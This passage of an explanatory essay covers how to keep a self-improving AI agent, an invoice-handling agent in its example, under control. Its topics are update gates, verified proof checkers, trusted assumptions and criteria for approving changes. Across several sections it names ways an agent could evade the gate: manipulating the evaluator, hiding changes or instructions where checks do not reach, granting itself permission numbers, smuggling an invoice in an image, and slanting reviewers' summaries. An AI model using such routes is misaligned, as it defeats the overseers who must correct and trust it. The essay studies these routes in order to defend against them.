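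Rules that pass when tested one at a time can still do harm together. With one model on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps, the harness raised scores by 0.017 in the first quarter of the run but lowered them by 0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. This was the clearest decline among the five runs with enough data to look for one. The harness retests its stored failures with all the rules in force, but the test is set to detect a drop of at least 0.05 in a single session, so it was unlikely to detect a smaller loss spread over many tasks.

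Tayebati and colleagues assume that the agent isn't adversarial, so they don't defend against one that manipulates the evaluator or stores its changes somewhere the gate doesn't check. The gate also can't detect harm that its measures don't cover or that appears only in situations missing from its stored sessions. Its measures track task performance, so it would need others to enforce something like the no-data rule. A candidate rule is already in force during a live trial, so an invoice agent could send real invoices under it before the gate rejected it.

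### Small programs that check proofs

When people can state a requirement precisely, the fixed part of the check can be a small proof checker, while the agent or any other untrusted system searches for the proofs. Checking a proof doesn't take great skill, even if finding it does, so the checker can stay the same as the agent becomes more capable. An ordinary test or reviewer is much more likely to fall behind.

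For example, the company might ask a solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy a list of conditions, whether any series of tool calls could send out an invoice without permission. If the solver finds one, staff can look at it. If it reports that there is none, they have nothing to look at and have to trust the solver, unless it also gives a proof. Here is a tiny case, with two statements $x$ and $y$ that can each be true or false:

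1. $x$ or $y$
2. $x$ or not $y$
3. not $x$ or $y$
4. not $x$ or not $y$

No choice of $x$ and $y$ satisfies all four conditions. The solver can prove this in two steps by naming the conditions to use, in order:

- **From 1 and 2, $x$ is true.** If $x$ were false, condition 1 would make $y$ true, and condition 2 would then fail.
- **From that result, 3 and 4, there is a contradiction.** Since $x$ is true, condition 3 makes $y$ true, and condition 4 fails.

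The checker only has to follow the references, even if the solver spent days finding them. Verified checkers of this kind are already in use. According to CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking*, two of the project's checkers audit the results of the annual solver competitions.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote all the code and proofs for a set of such checkers. A person reviewed the specifications, which state what each checker must guarantee, and the project then froze them so that the agents couldn't change them. The work uncovered wrong "no solution" answers from several solvers, including the widely used z3, and three existing proof checkers that accepted bad proofs. In tests with planted faults, the verified checkers rejected every false proof, but some of the ordinary tools that enforced the project's rules had gaps. A company that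 installs a verified checker should therefore test the tools that protect it just as carefully.

A few theorem provers have been proved correct down to the machine code. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) proved that the prover Milawa never accepts a false statement when it runs on software they built for it. The proof covers the 1,700 lines of Lisp in Milawa's core and the 8,200 lines of machine code that run it. It doesn't cover the operating system, the processor, or a 200-line program that sets aside memory and starts the verified code. Work on the proof also revealed two minor bugs in the core that several careful readers had missed. In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar report a similar proof for a version of HOL Light, a more powerful prover.

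Milawa is also a rare example of a program that safely replaces its own checker. It starts with a simple proof checker and replaces it several times, each time with one that can take larger steps. Before each replacement, the current checker must approve a proof that the new one is sound. According to Milawa's web page, this means the new checker accepts only formulas that the first one would also accept.

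The Löbian obstacle doesn't prevent this, because Milawa only has to prove that whatever the new checker accepts also has a proof under the original rules, not that everything it can prove is true. Its designers decided that this guarantee is a good enough reason to accept a formula, and Davis and Myreen justified that decision in a separate, stronger system. The new checkers make proofs shorter but don't extend what Milawa can prove. In this respect, Milawa resembles the chain of chocolate programs that never get better at judging successors.

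### What a valid proof leaves open

A checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it proves what the company cares about. Freezing a specification protects it from tampering, but Philipp points out that a wrong specification can be frozen too. Suppose the company has a proof that every outbound transfer carries a permission number. An agent could satisfy that requirement by issuing permission numbers to itself, or by getting permission to send a logo and hiding an invoice in the image file.

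Proofs about the checkers have similar gaps. Philipp notes that one of his soundness theorems would still hold if the checker secretly copied its input somewhere else. The theorem about Milawa would hold for a program that always stops with an error, so Davis and Myreen also had to run Milawa to show that it does useful work. In another case, a solver ignored some of the commands in its input and gave a valid proof for the resulting problem, which a careless user could have taken as a proof about the original problem.

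Alignment is harder to specify than any of these requirements. Nobody has a formal statement of "the agent does what the company would want" that covers situations the company hasn't considered. Even with such a statement, nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network satisfies it. Proofs work better for parts of the scaffold with a precise job, such as the filter on outbound traffic, the code that writes the log, or the gate. A verified filter can make a badly behaved model less dangerous without making it aligned.

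### Where the chain of checks ends

The fixed part also needs a check, and so does whatever checks it. Davis and Myreen list what a skeptic could still doubt about Milawa. HOL4, the prover that checked their proof, could have a bug, and so could the computer it ran on. Their model of the processor could be wrong, or a real processor could fail to match it. The operating system could interfere. Their definitions might not mean what they intended.

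Such doubts are reasonable. CompCert is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source code specifies. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), CompCert has still had bugs, some of which could have made it produce wrong code without warning.

Researchers can extend a proof to lower layers of the system. *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019) lists five possible stopping points, from an idealised description of the code to the physical process that makes the chip. Carneiro stopped at machine code because a proof about one chip design applies only to that design, and outsiders can't check it unless the manufacturer publishes the design. *Granite* (2026) reaches the processor's circuits but still assumes, among other things, a description, about 700 lines long, of what the processor should do.

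A prover can't complete the chain by verifying itself either. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) explains that researchers who verify the logic HOL within HOL expect to need an extra axiom because of Gödel's theorem. The company will always have to accept some unproven assumptions about hardware, specifications and people.

Trusting the processor is an unproved assumption, as trusting the agent's own report would be, but it is the safer of the two. An update to the agent can corrupt its report but can't normally corrupt the processor. A processor fault is also no more likely when the agent misbehaves, so a pass is much stronger evidence of alignment than it would be if misalignment made the check more likely to malfunction.

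Outside assumptions are also easier to test. Many other people use the same processors and proof checkers and may notice faults. The company can run the checker on different hardware or, as in Wheeler's diverse double-compiling, use an unrelated compiler to check how it was built. The company can also keep the same assumptions after every update, whereas a chain of agents that approve their successors adds a new assumption each time.

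The assumption that people can check the agent independently is the least secure of these, because the agent can influence what they read. If a manager approves a specification after reading only the agent's summary, the approval still depends on the agent. Reviews by other AI systems may not be independent either. Philipp's agents worked separately, but nearly all ran on the same model, so a reviewer could easily share the misunderstanding of the agent whose work it was checking. He suggests using a second family of models.

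### What a fixed check costs

A fixed test becomes less useful as the agent improves or learns what is in it. This happened when the Red Queen Gödel Machine couldn't replace its reviewer. The company can replace the test itself, or allow a new evaluator only if it does better on cases with known answers, but someone has to keep collecting those cases.

Fixed evaluators also contain mistakes that people have to correct. During the harness's development, the evaluators unfairly marked agents down for using its own tools. In one sample, 14% of the evaluators' written explanations listed such tool use as a fault. After the researchers changed the evaluators' instructions, the share fell to 0.17%. An agent allowed to edit those instructions could also have made the evaluators more lenient.

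Checking also takes time and money. With the harness, total spending was 1.72 times as high, and runs took about 1.7 to 7 times as long, mainly because the agent had to wait for the evaluator. Building a verified checker used to take years of expert work. Milawa and the software that runs it, for example, took about four person-years. Philipp's project suggests that AI agents may now greatly reduce this work, although people still have to get the specifications right.

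A cautious checker also rejects some good updates. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) describes a checker for automatic improvements to programs written in Scratch, a programming language for beginners. The checker rejects any change it cannot verify. In return, the untrusted program that proposes changes can attempt more ambitious ones without adding to what reviewers must trust. The loss may be small for the kind of work a checker was built for. In one of Philipp's tests, solvers attempted 15,693 proofs in a supported format, and both checkers accepted all but 31. Answers to a new kind of problem would usually fall outside the format, so the checkers would reject even correct ones.

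### The dispute over a fixed top level

Some researchers would accept a permanent top level, where the system can improve everything except the procedure that judges its improvements. A system can become very capable under this restriction. Neural networks already gain abilities that nobody programmed while the learning algorithm stays the same, and mathematics has similarly grown enormously over the past century while relying on much the same axioms. People can also study one fixed procedure much more thoroughly than a series of new ones. Keeping the procedure fixed avoids much of the Löbian obstacle too, because no version of the system has to approve a replacement. People who want an AI system for one large but limited task may not need unlimited self-improvement.

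Others expect a strongly self-improving system to outgrow any fixed procedure. Its work may become too complex to evaluate with the tests, and the more freely it can act, the more ways it has to change without submitting an update. For example, it could write a separate program to do its work, or keep instructions in a file that nobody monitors. Training could also produce a network containing a planning process with its own preferences about self-improvement, even if the official learning algorithm never changes. A proof that training would eventually remove such a process offers little reassurance if the company starts using the system before that happens. Developers may also loosen a slow approval process when competitors don't have one.

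The second argument is a good reason not to promise that today's gates will work forever, but it doesn't support letting the system edit the gate. If the system's work is too advanced for the gate to judge, people will have even more trouble judging a new gate it proposes. It is safer to stop accepting updates until people have a better gate, even if that means losing some improvements. Moser and colleagues proved that no automatic gate can be right about every possible update, so the company needs a plan for updates its gate can't judge.

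The argument is also weak for an agent like the invoice agent. The harness's main problems were that it tested each rule on too few sessions and let too many rules accumulate. The company could fix both without giving the agent any control over the gate.

### When to approve a change

The table applies this to the invoice company, assuming that the test cases, the gate and the record of approvals are out of the agent's reach. The evidence in the middle column would be enough for ordinary updates, but not for a system that could cause severe or irreversible harm. An update that makes several kinds of change has to meet the standard for each. Changes to the checking procedure also need new tests of the safeguards around it. Pu and colleagues warn that a system that can revise its own auditing or rollback procedures may weaken later oversight.

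| Kind of change | Evidence that suffices | Sign that approval should be withheld |
|---|---|---|
| A note or working instruction | It fixes the failure on replay, causes no clear loss on a broad set of protected cases, and a person has read it | It redefines a term in a rule, or it passed only a live trial without protected cases |
| Many small changes together | The current agent does as well as the first approved version on hidden cases, with breaches of the no-data rule counted separately | Each change passed, but the total score is falling or breaches are rising |
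| A new tool or other code | A person has reviewed the source, the running program matches a clean rebuild, and the log agrees with the firewall's record | The log has gaps, or the tool changes what the logger records |
| Code with a precise requirement, such as the outbound filter | An independent checker accepts the proof, and a person has read the exact statement and its assumptions | The proof is about a different statement, or it assumes the part that matters |
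| The model's weights | Enough hidden cases show that any loss is below a set limit, and a saved old model and an unrelated model both find no new breaches | The only good verdict comes from the new model, or the judges disagree and nobody has read the cases |
| The evaluator or the tests | Both agents have scores from both evaluators, and the new evaluator agrees better with cases that people have labelled | The agent improves only under the new evaluator |
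| The gate or the update procedure | People outside the loop approve it after it rejects planted bad updates, including kinds its designers hadn't seen | The main evidence is the record of past updates under the old procedure |
| The rule, the permissions or the record of approvals | The people responsible for the rule decide to change it | The agent has already made the change, or a test score is the only reason for it |
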